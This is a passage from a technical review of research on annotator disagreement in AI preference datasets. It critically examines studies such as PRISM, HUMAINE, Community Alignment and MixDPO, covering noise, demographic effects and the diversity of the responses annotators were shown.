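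The researchers treated a small score gap from an ordinary reward model as a sign of disagreement. This method scored between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing, as one would expect if the gaps are as large for pairs that annotators disagreed on as for other pairs.

They then trained distributional reward models, which give each response a range of scores, so that a wide range can signal disagreement. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 to 0.615, while accuracy in predicting preferences stayed at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how annotators' scores will spread over the five-point scale reached 0.648, about 0.16 above the best ordinary model. Its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary model trained on majority labels. The text of the responses evidently contains some clues about disagreement. But with an AUROC of 0.615, a model shown one pair that annotators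 disagreed on and one they agreed on would misidentify the disputed pair nearly four times in ten. The method could help developers decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it could not replace those annotators.

Zhang and colleagues also used the HelpSteer2 version to search WildBench, a set of user prompts on which a language model judges chatbots' answers. Of the 50 prompts this version ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge rated the complying response higher in all 21. A chatbot whose developer chose a cautious policy would lose points on such prompts, even though people disagree about the right response.

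### Whether the preferences are stable

Much of this analysis assumes that annotators already had preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

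They looked for cases where the same person had scored two identical or very similar items on a 100-point scale, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 (36%) were. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall unless a few people with many comparisons were unusually consistent.

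The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent the annotators were. The comparisons came from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differed in ways that should change the rating. For example, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and its partner asked for a more graphic version. In about 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent comparisons, the annotator gave the higher harm rating to the prompt that the researchers considered worse. Under their stricter count, which allows for this and does not treat moderate differences as inconsistent, 78 of the 673 comparisons (12%) were inconsistent.

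In one of the remaining cases, a person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and a reworded version as 0. Even here the two wordings may not be equivalent, since annotators on average rated the first one 15 points higher.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator scored a polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no view to express, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but unsettled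 opinion. The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, their analysis cannot show how often people give the same score again.

These results concern scores, which can change while preferences stay the same. Someone who marks everything 20 points lower on a bad day may still prefer the same response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of two concrete responses probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

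Removing inconsistent annotators can shift a dataset's overall judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that unstable judgments make content look less harmful. Another possibility is that people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to contradict themselves, in which case the filter would favour strict annotators over lenient ones. Demographic traits and political views predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it by selecting annotators on those characteristics.

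### How much disagreement noise could produce

Modest inconsistency in annotators' own choices can make them appear to disagree with each other on many pairs. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again in 74% of cases when they had first called it "much better", and in 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

If all annotators prefer the same response but each label has a 15% chance of being wrong, a person judging the same pair twice would choose the same response about 74% of the time. Label errors alone would split four such annotators on 48% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref.

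MultiPref's annotators may have been more consistent than this. The repeat test was small, and some who did not repeat their choice may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The calculation still shows that a large share of divided pairs is not, by itself, evidence of preference conflict.

### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators can also choose different responses when they would be content with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt, and each person could accept as many as they liked. In 70% of these judgments, the person accepted more than one response. For a prompt about when Malaysia became independent, for instance, someone might accept both a response that gives 1957,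 when Malaya gained independence, and one that gives 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three annotators. Chua and colleagues call this hidden consensus, because a procedure that keeps only the most popular response discards the others. But the figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test.

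The objection to forced choice doesn't depend on that figure. If annotators must choose one response, the data will always show a winner, even when every annotator would have been happy with either. MultiPref partly avoids this problem by allowing ties. HelpSteer2's annotators could give both responses a 5, but that information is lost once researchers keep only the difference between the scores.

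A person can find two responses acceptable and still reliably prefer the shorter one. Acceptability helps show how much is at stake when annotators disagree. If two annotators choose opposite responses but would each accept the other's choice, a chatbot that gives either response consistently does little harm, but if each finds the other's choice unacceptable, both responses would serve one of the annotators badly.

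### What repeat judgments would settle

Researchers could find out how much of MultiPref's disagreement lasts by showing the lone dissenter in a three-to-one split the same pair again a few days later, with the earlier choice hidden and the order of the responses reversed. If annotators err 15% of the time, a dissenter who had slipped would join the majority 85% of the time, while one with a real preference would repeat the original choice 85% of the time, so one extra judgment would separate the two cases fairly well. Repeating a random sample of all judgments would also let researchers estimate the error rate, which they otherwise have to assume. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would be informative.

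One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so consistent answers would not prove that their values conflict. Researchers would have to ask annotators how they understood the task. They would also need a separate question about acceptability to learn whether a lasting preference matters much to an annotator.

The repeat rate also limits how well annotator metadata can predict labels. With 15% random error, even a researcher who knew every annotator's true preference would predict only 85% of the labels correctly. Age, gender and nationality can explain at most the disagreement that would remain if the same people judged again.

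## HUMAINE and a US–German study: which traits go with disagreement

Disagreement that persists on a second judgment may still be unrelated to the traits a dataset records. Two studies published in 2026 looked for traits that go with disagreement and found different ones. In HUMAINE, where people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared chatbots, preferences differed most between age groups. In a study of American and German participants, ratings differed by gender, politics and ethnicity, but differed by age for only one of five qualities.

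### How HUMAINE collected its comparisons

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a study in which 23,404 people compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two anonymous chatbots at once. After at least three exchanges, and typically six, they picked the better chatbot or called a tie on each of four specific qualities, and then overall. The overall choice is close to a preference label, but it covers a whole conversation instead of a single response.

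The researchers set recruitment targets for 22 demographic groups, or strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person could count towards several groups, such as Hispanic, Democrat and aged 18 to 34. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so even groups that are small in the population had a reasonable number.

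Sending the same messages to both chatbots kept the conversations comparable within a pair. Topics still varied between people, so a difference between age groups may partly reflect what each group chose to talk about.

### One skill score and three offsets

Petrova and colleagues analysed the comparisons with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Every chatbot has a global skill score. It also has an offset for each age, ethnic and political group, which measures how much better or worse it does with that group than with the average group on the same axis. For a given participant, the advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B is:

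η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (offsets of A − offsets of B) / √3

Here "offsets" means the sum of a chatbot's offsets for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps three offsets together on the same scale as one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are then:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

The parameter ν sets how readily people call a tie, and each quality has its own.

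Suppose A is slightly stronger than B overall, with a skill gap of 0.05. Younger people's offsets favour A by 0.15, older people's favour B by 0.15, and the middle group has no offset either way. Leaving ties aside, A wins 57% of comparisons among younger people, 52% in the middle group and 48% among older people. The older group therefore ranks B above A, although A's win rates among younger and older people differ by only nine points.

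Each axis also has a parameter, τ, for the size of its variation. If the age groups behave almost identically, τ for age will be close to zero and will pull every chatbot's age offsets towards zero, but clear differences make τ larger and let the offsets spread out. This makes extreme estimates less likely for small groups, because the model weighs their few comparisons against how much groups on that axis usually differ. Before any data are included, the model starts from the assumption that differences are small, with a typical offset changing a chatbot's win rate against an equal opponent by about two percentage points.

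To rank the chatbots for the whole population, the researchers take the census-weighted average of each chatbot's offsets and add it to the chatbot's skill. A group that makes up 6% of the population then counts for 6% of the average on its axis, however many of its members took part. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The reweighting corrects for who took part, but it still gives each chatbot a single score, which a small group's preferences barely affect.

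The model assumes that offsets add up, so that being over 55 changes a Democrat's preferences in the same way as a Republican's. In DICES, by contrast, the effect of gender depended on race. Petrova and colleagues tested the assumption on tie rates. In the US, age and politics combined almost additively, with interactions explaining only 7% of the variation between groups. In the UK, interactions between politics and ethnicity explained 50%, and the tie rate among Black supporters of the party Reform UK differed from the additive prediction by 8.5 percentage points. Chance may account for much of that gap, because the group provided only 26 observations, which gives its tie rate a standard error of about six points. The test also covers only how often people called a tie, and which chatbot they preferred may not follow the same pattern.

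### How much of a rank shift is noise

The main measure of disagreement in HUMAINE is the average distance between a chatbot's rank within a group and its overall rank. This was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first among them in both countries.

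Ranks exaggerate small differences when many models are close together, so a shift of 2.8 places out of 28 may reflect only a small change in win rate. If the models in the middle of the table have average win rates half a percentage point apart, one that gains two points among older people will rise four places in their ranking. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so the order of those models would change somewhat if the study were repeated with new people.

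On average, each model took part in about 130 to 190 comparisons within a group, so its raw win rate there has a standard error of about four points. The hierarchical model reduces this error by using data from the other groups, but some error will remain in the rankings.

The shift of 2.8 places for age, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity, suggests that age matters more. But subtracting 1.3 from 2.8 doesn't show how much of the age shift is real, because the model shrinks offsets less on an axis with a large τ, which lets through more noise along with the real differences. A permutation test like the one for DICES would separate the two better. If randomly shuffling the participants' ages produced shifts of only one place, most of the 2.8 would be real.

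Magistral's decline with age appeared in both countries, among different participants, so chance is a less likely explanation for that model. Prolific's review of 2025, *Product Updates*, reports that age remained the largest source of disagreement as newer chatbots joined the leaderboard.

Later results support caution about individual ranks. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data through June 2026, describes neighbouring models in the middle of the table as "near coin flips", and the company now groups models into statistical tiers. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models did the reverse. A shift of that size among 51 models is equivalent to about two places among 28. Demographic traits explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged, for example in whether they thought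 the winner was better at everything or at one thing. According to Prolific, a slight tilt in each person's judgments can still move a model several places in a group's ranking when averaged over thousands of people. The company has not yet asked people to repeat their comparisons, so it cannot tell how much of the remaining variation is stable.

All three researchers behind the original paper work for Prolific, which sells researchers and AI developers access to pre-screened participants. The company also uses its experience with HUMAINE in paid projects for customers. It therefore benefits if developers conclude they need demographically balanced samples. The 1% figure weakens the simplest case for such samples, though Prolific's proposed alternative, psychological profiles of participants, would also require recruiting people. The researchers released their dataset, so others can check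 the results without relying on the company's analysis.

### How often groups prefer opposite models

A rank shift does not show whether two groups prefer opposite models, because both can prefer A to B while ranking A differently against the other models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures reversals directly. For a given pair of models, it calculates the probability that the majorities of two randomly drawn groups prefer different models, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. This sign-flip probability is closer to preference conflict than a rank shift is, although it compares whole models over many prompts.

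They applied it to LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors submit prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. LMArena records no demographic traits, so they grouped votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The five pairs of models with the most disagreement had sign-flip probabilities of 42% to 47%.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, people writing in English cast 54 of the 86 votes and preferred Opus. The Polish, Russian and Chinese groups cast the other 32 and preferred Gemini. If two groups are drawn at random in proportion to their votes, the probability that they prefer different models is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 47%. This matches the published figure, although the formal definition rules out drawing the same group twice and this calculation allows it. The probability calculated this way cannot exceed 50%, so 47% is close to the maximum. It also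 ignores the size of each group's majority, so a group split 51 to 49 counts as much as one split 90 to 10.

That makes the measure very sensitive to noise. Only five of the 86 votes came from people writing in Chinese. If 60% of all such users preferred Opus, five votes would still show a majority for Gemini about 32% of the time. And if two models were equally good for everybody, four groups would all lean the same way only one time in eight. Khalaf and colleagues compared 23 models, or 253 pairs, and the results for the five most extreme pairs are the most likely to be partly due to chance.

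They also charted reversals in HUMAINE between ethnic groups and between political groups, but not between age groups, which had the largest rank shifts. This analysis used 15 models, or 105 pairs. The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes, an average of about 13 per pair, which is too few to establish which of two similar models the group prefers.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that groups differ. They looked for a mix of models that would raise the win rate in whichever group it served worst, then tested it on the held-out 20% of votes. The worst-served group's win rate rose on these votes in both LMArena and HUMAINE. A mix tuned to chance differences between groups should gain little on held-out votes. Some of the improvement may have come from using several models instead of one, which also made the results more stable between old votes and new ones.

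### A shared set of responses in two countries

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, used only prompts about gender. Their 1,095 participants in the US and Germany each rated five responses drawn at random from a shared pool of 1,761. Participants marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or biased by gender stereotypes, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

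The prompts came largely from collections designed to provoke bad answers, and an old model without safety training wrote the responses. According to the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2025), the researchers gave the model varied instructions, such as to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. One prompt asked why women are "such a pain in the ass". The model replied that women are a blessing to humanity, intelligent, caring and nurturing. Some people will see that reply as kind and others as a stereotype, and one person can see it as both. Participants who rated a response as emotionally aware also rated it as stereotypically biased 33.5% of the time.

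Each response had 3.1 raters on average, compared with 104 in DICES-350. Black participants made up 12.6% of the sample, so with random assignment only about a third of responses would have had any Black rater. The study can therefore show general tendencies across many responses, but not which responses divide the groups.

Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but they count "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. By that measure, three people who picked points on the scale at random would disagree 96% of the time.

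### What the regression measures

The researchers estimated the effect of each trait with an ordinal mixed regression. "Ordinal" means that the model uses the order of the five answers without assuming that the steps between them are equal. As in the DICES model, thresholds divide an underlying scale into the possible answers, here four thresholds for five answers:

log-odds(rating above threshold k) = country + gender + age + politics + ethnicity + participant + context − threshold k

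"Mixed" refers to the participant and context terms. The participant term has the same function as the annotator term in the DICES model, and the context is apparently the instruction that the response answers. Each trait has the same effect at all four thresholds, measured against a reference group of White, liberal American women aged 18 to 30.

Effects in such a model are changes in odds, and the published percentages presumably are too. If so, the finding that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did means that men's odds of rating a response above any given level of toxicity were 18% lower. The last column converts each change in odds into a share of people, for a response that half of the comparison group would call toxic, helpful and so on.

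| Quality | Groups compared | Change in odds of a higher rating | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | −18% | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | −20.9% | 44% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | +27.9% | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | +27% | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black with White participants | +58% | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Black with White participants | +44% | 59% |
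| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 with 18–30 | −40.6% | 37% |

The political effects deserve the least confidence. The study makes about 17 comparisons between a group and its reference category for each quality, or about 85 in total, and chance would put about four of them below the 0.05 cut-off. The effect of politics on emotional awareness passed only that cut-off, while most of the others passed stricter ones. The sample included 98 self-described conservatives. Political labels also differ in meaning between the two countries. In Germany, "liberal" often refers to support for free markets, but the regression estimates a single effect of being conservative instead of liberal for both countries.

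The reported effect of age on helpfulness is in the 94 participants aged 51 to 60. A steady change with age would presumably continue beyond 60, but the study had only 46 participants over 60, so it had little chance of detecting this.

The regression can only show that one group gives higher ratings in general, because it has no term that lets a trait matter more for one response than for another. As with strictness in DICES, that difference need not change which of two responses people prefer, so none of these effects is a preference conflict in itself.

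### Disagreement inside the groups

Within each group, agreement on toxicity was modest. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for men and for women; 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives; and 0.44 for Black participants and 0.35 for White participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that members of a group disagree 62% as much as they would by chance.

Women and men differ on average here, but each group contains nearly the full range of opinion. If half of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of men would too, so most of the disagreement is between people of the same gender. A model trained on women's ratings learns an average of conflicting opinions and may suit many women no better than a model trained on everyone's ratings.

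The alphas are also not enough to establish that any group has a shared outlook of its own. That would require the corresponding figures for agreement across groups, as in the DICES analysis.

### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues then tested whether the group differences carry over into chatbots. They used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated this with seven base models and combined the results.

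Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training a model on a group's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to its emotional awareness, and training it on a group's emotional awareness ratings made no significant difference to its toxicity.

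These differences are small but statistically significant, and they come from a small amount of data. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness in total, and balancing the groups limited the White participants' ratings to the same number.

Black and conservative participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. These participants may have been more lenient, and raters who find most responses emotionally aware give the training process fewer clear examples of what to avoid. Or the groups may mean different things by emotional awareness, so that each model learned its own group's version.

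The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the outputs. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but neither its judgments nor the experts' can stand in for those of each group. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as White liberals do, models trained on White or liberal ratings will score higher even if every model works equally well for the group whose ratings it was trained on. A fairer test would ask people from each group which of the two models they prefer.

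### Keeping every rating

Another experiment pooled all participants and varied how the researchers handled disagreement about toxicity. The figures are changes in GPT-4o-mini's toxicity score compared with the untrained model, so a larger reduction is better.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
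| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The first claim has better support than the second.

Part of the gap may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority vote gives at most one for each of the 1,761 responses. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 responses, which could explain its poor result even if losing minority views had no effect.

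Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one per response, so the number of ratings doesn't fully explain the results. An average still reflects how far a dissenter's rating is from the others. If three people rate a response 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority vote is 2 but the average is 3. With only three raters and five possible answers, there may also be no majority. Majority vote did little better than using one person's rating, which suggests that it discarded most of the information from the other raters.

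The researchers' test of different rating scales supports the same conclusion. Without changing how they combined people's views, they reduced the five-point ratings to three points, and the improvement shrank from 0.242 to 0.225. It shrank to 0.198 when they reduced the ratings to "agree" or "disagree".

A model trained on every rating is still a pooled model, because DPO doesn't use information about who gave which rating. The experiment also measured success by lower toxicity according to one judge. It therefore gives developers a good reason to keep individual ratings, but it doesn't show that people in the minority would like the resulting chatbot any better.

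### Why the studies name different traits

HUMAINE could not have found an effect of gender, because its model has no offset for gender. The US–German study was well suited to finding one, since all its prompts were about gender. Age effects were harder to detect in that study because it had only 140 participants over 50, whereas HUMAINE recruited people over 55 as one of three age groups in each country.

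The two studies also measured different things. In HUMAINE, people compared two chatbots, so a general tendency to be strict or generous cancels out, leaving only relative preferences. In the US–German study, people rated one response at a time, and the regression picks up that tendency. Men could be more lenient about toxicity than women and still show no difference in a comparison like HUMAINE's.

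The two studies also differ in subject matter. By an automated classification, 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health and sport. Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner, so they had little chance to disagree about harm. In the US–German study, age mattered only for helpfulness, which is probably closer to what HUMAINE's participants were judging, so the two studies' results on age are compatible.

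A third study from 2026, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues), found almost no demographic differences. The researchers showed 550 people, mostly American or British, scenarios in which someone asks for advice and has two options. One option always expressed a disposition (empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of one's emotions) and the other went against it. In one scenario, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team wonders whether to admit it. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 scenarios.

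Men chose the empathetic option 43% of the time and women 41%, and both chose the assertive option 49% of the time. Americans and people in England differed by no more than two percentage points on three of the dispositions and by four on control of emotions. The largest gap between sizeable age groups was on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 favoured the empathetic option 47% of the time and older groups 41% or 42%. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the choices as consistent across groups.

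This is evidence against broad differences in outlook, such as women always favouring the more empathetic advice. It is much weaker evidence against conflict over particular answers, because each figure averages hundreds of scenarios. If younger people favoured empathy more than older people in half of the scenarios and less in the other half, the averages could be identical. Comparing the groups scenario by scenario would reveal such a pattern, but with ten raters per scenario, each age group has only a few.

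## Community Alignment: how the choice of responses hides conflict

Annotators can only disagree about the responses they are shown. If those responses are too similar, people who want opposite things will give matching labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Some people would like the chatbot to affirm their faith, while others want secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A developer who samples two responses from an ordinary chatbot will probably get two secular ones.

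Suppose one of the two responses is warmer, and 80% of both religious and secular annotators choose it. Comparing the groups shows no difference, no matter how many annotators there are or how much the dataset records about them. A reward model trained on these labels learns to favour warmth. The labels provide no evidence about religious condolences, so the model's score for one is a guess extrapolated from other prompts.

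*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurable preferences" for the features on which a dataset's paired responses differ. If the two responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the labels cannot show which kind any annotator prefers.

### A survey in five countries

Zhang and Milli's team, most of them at Meta, tested how far ordinary chatbot responses fall short of the range people want. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual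 autonomy.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated, and chose the best of four responses. One was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the same model wrote the other three under instructions to vary their values. The researchers picked those three so that two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. They used the two World Values Survey dimensions for 42 of the 60 prompts, and gender roles or individualism for the rest.

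A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries, the scores centred on "balanced" and spread widely in every direction. The researchers attribute this similarity between countries to the everyday, non-political prompts.

Twenty-one language models also answered the same prompts freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced response that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values on average. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

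### Where the 41% figure comes from

The paper's headline result is that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues computed this by taking the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions, then counting the people who scored at least that high on both. A person far more secular than any of the models still counts as a match, so the figure is not the share of cases in which a model gave someone their favourite answer.

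The result also depends on how noisy the human scores are. American participants judged about 14 prompts each on the two dimensions and chose the default response 61% of the time. The main analysis excludes those choices because the default usually gave people a second secular or self-expressive option. That leaves five or six choices per American, or about three on each dimension.

If people had picked at random among the three remaining responses, then after three picks on a dimension, 37% of them would average out on the traditional side, 37% on the secular side, and 26% exactly in the middle. About 40% would score in the middle or higher on both dimensions, since (0.37 + 0.26)² ≈ 0.40. If the lowest model scores were close to the middle, random choice would nearly reproduce the published figure.

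Real participants surely did not choose at random, but we can't tell from the spread of their scores how much of it reflects lasting values. Each model's score, by contrast, averages about 21 prompts per dimension, so the models would cluster more tightly than people even if they were equally varied. The finding that the models lean in the same direction is firmer, because noise would have scattered them around the middle. The size of the lean is less certain, because GPT-4o had to pick the more secular of two responses, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one usually scored a full 1.

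### Asking for four different responses at once

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. This randomness changes the wording more than the values. On average across the models, a set of four such responses included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's responses began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind.

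Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the model has written one kind of response, it is less likely to write another of that kind. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now produced one response suggesting the user might need a break, one offering to talk through the task, one proposing five minutes of work, and one remarking that life isn't all about productivity.

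The share of response sets with at least one response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The method therefore reduces missed conflict but doesn't eliminate it, because many sets still lacked one or both kinds of response.

### Whether the difference reaches the trained model

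The researchers then tested what a chatbot can learn from each kind of response set. They used the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama alone. Instead of collecting human labels, they used GPT-4o to simulate an annotator who always prefers the response closest to one chosen value.

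The table shows results for a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, trained first on the preferred responses and then with DPO. Each figure is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model closer to the target value than the original model, so 50% means no change.

| Value the simulated annotator prefers | Independent samples, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
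|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

When all four responses are equally traditional, the simulated annotator's choice is arbitrary, and training on arbitrary choices teaches the chatbot nothing about tradition. Using 21 models helped little because they all leaned the same way. The paper's statement that existing data "fail" to teach these preferences is slightly too strong, since PRISM's own responses shifted the chatbot on three of the four values.

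Negatively correlated samples did not always do better, either. When the researchers put ten examples in the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt instead of training it, its win rate on survival values was 43% with these samples and 49% with PRISM's responses. Real people also weigh accuracy, length and tone, so their labels would carry a weaker signal about values than those of the simulated annotator, which considers only values.

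### The dataset and the tests it allows

Meta used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At each turn of a conversation, the annotators chose one of four responses. On the first turn, three of the responses were diverse and one was a default. On later turns, all four were diverse. Some conversations began with a prompt from the researchers and others with the annotator's own. The metadata include age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation.

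At least ten people judged the same set of responses for each of 2,582 prompts. With five annotators from each of two groups, even a perfect split on one prompt has a p-value of 0.008, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 2,582 tests. As in DICES, the overlap is better for finding patterns across many prompts. Comparisons between countries are usually also comparisons between languages, because only Americans and some Indians worked in the same language. The researchers used Llama to generate 1,146 prompts in English and had professional translators put them into the other languages, so the 2,582 must include translations.

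The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, which is enough to test whether a person's preferences are lasting. The survey collected too few choices per person for this. Researchers could score each annotator's preference for traditional responses on half of their prompts and check whether the score predicts their choices on the other half. If it doesn't, the apparent conflict is mostly noise or depends on the prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which can show whether two people disagreed about values or only about length.

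The quality checks were less likely to remove sincere dissenters than those for DICES or HelpSteer2. In the attention tests, only one of the four responses was related to the prompt. Auditors also read annotators' explanations, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed such checks. The stated reasons for removal did not include disagreeing with other annotators.

The sample is still far from representative. Even annotators who worked in Hindi or Italian needed some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to write their explanations in it. Education was the hardest trait to balance. For example, only 6.5% of the French annotators had no schooling beyond secondary level. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics.

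### What later studies found in the data

Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two responses with a handful of features, and had a language model name each feature. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to discuss something related to their values. The features showed that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether a response raised environmental issues or offered practical steps.

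With length held constant, emphasising practical steps raised a response's win rate by 17 percentage points, and emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34. Environmental protection is one of the self-expression values, so here the diverse sampling produced many responses that most annotators rejected. Letting the weight of selected features vary by annotator improved predictions of unseen choices, which is evidence that some individual differences in preference persist across prompts.

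Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, compared whole datasets. In DPO, the parameter β also sets how decisively annotators are assumed to choose when one response scores higher than another. MixDPO replaces the single β with a distribution and learns its shape from the labels:

P(response 1 preferred) = average of σ(β × score gap) over the distribution of β

A wide distribution means that some labels fit a strong preference and others a weak one. Across several base models, the learned variance was generally highest for Community Alignment, lower for PRISM and lowest for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

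Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality and leave out disagreement about what quality is. Their results therefore don't rank the datasets by preference conflict. Because β is always positive, the response with the higher score always has more than a 50% chance of being preferred. If response 1 scores 20 points higher than response 2, a β of 0.1 gives it an 88% chance and a β of 0.02 gives it 60%. A group that firmly prefers response 2 can therefore only appear as weak support for response 1, just as indifferent or careless annotators would. The datasets also differ in how developers generated the responses, which could affect the variance even if the same people had labelled all three.

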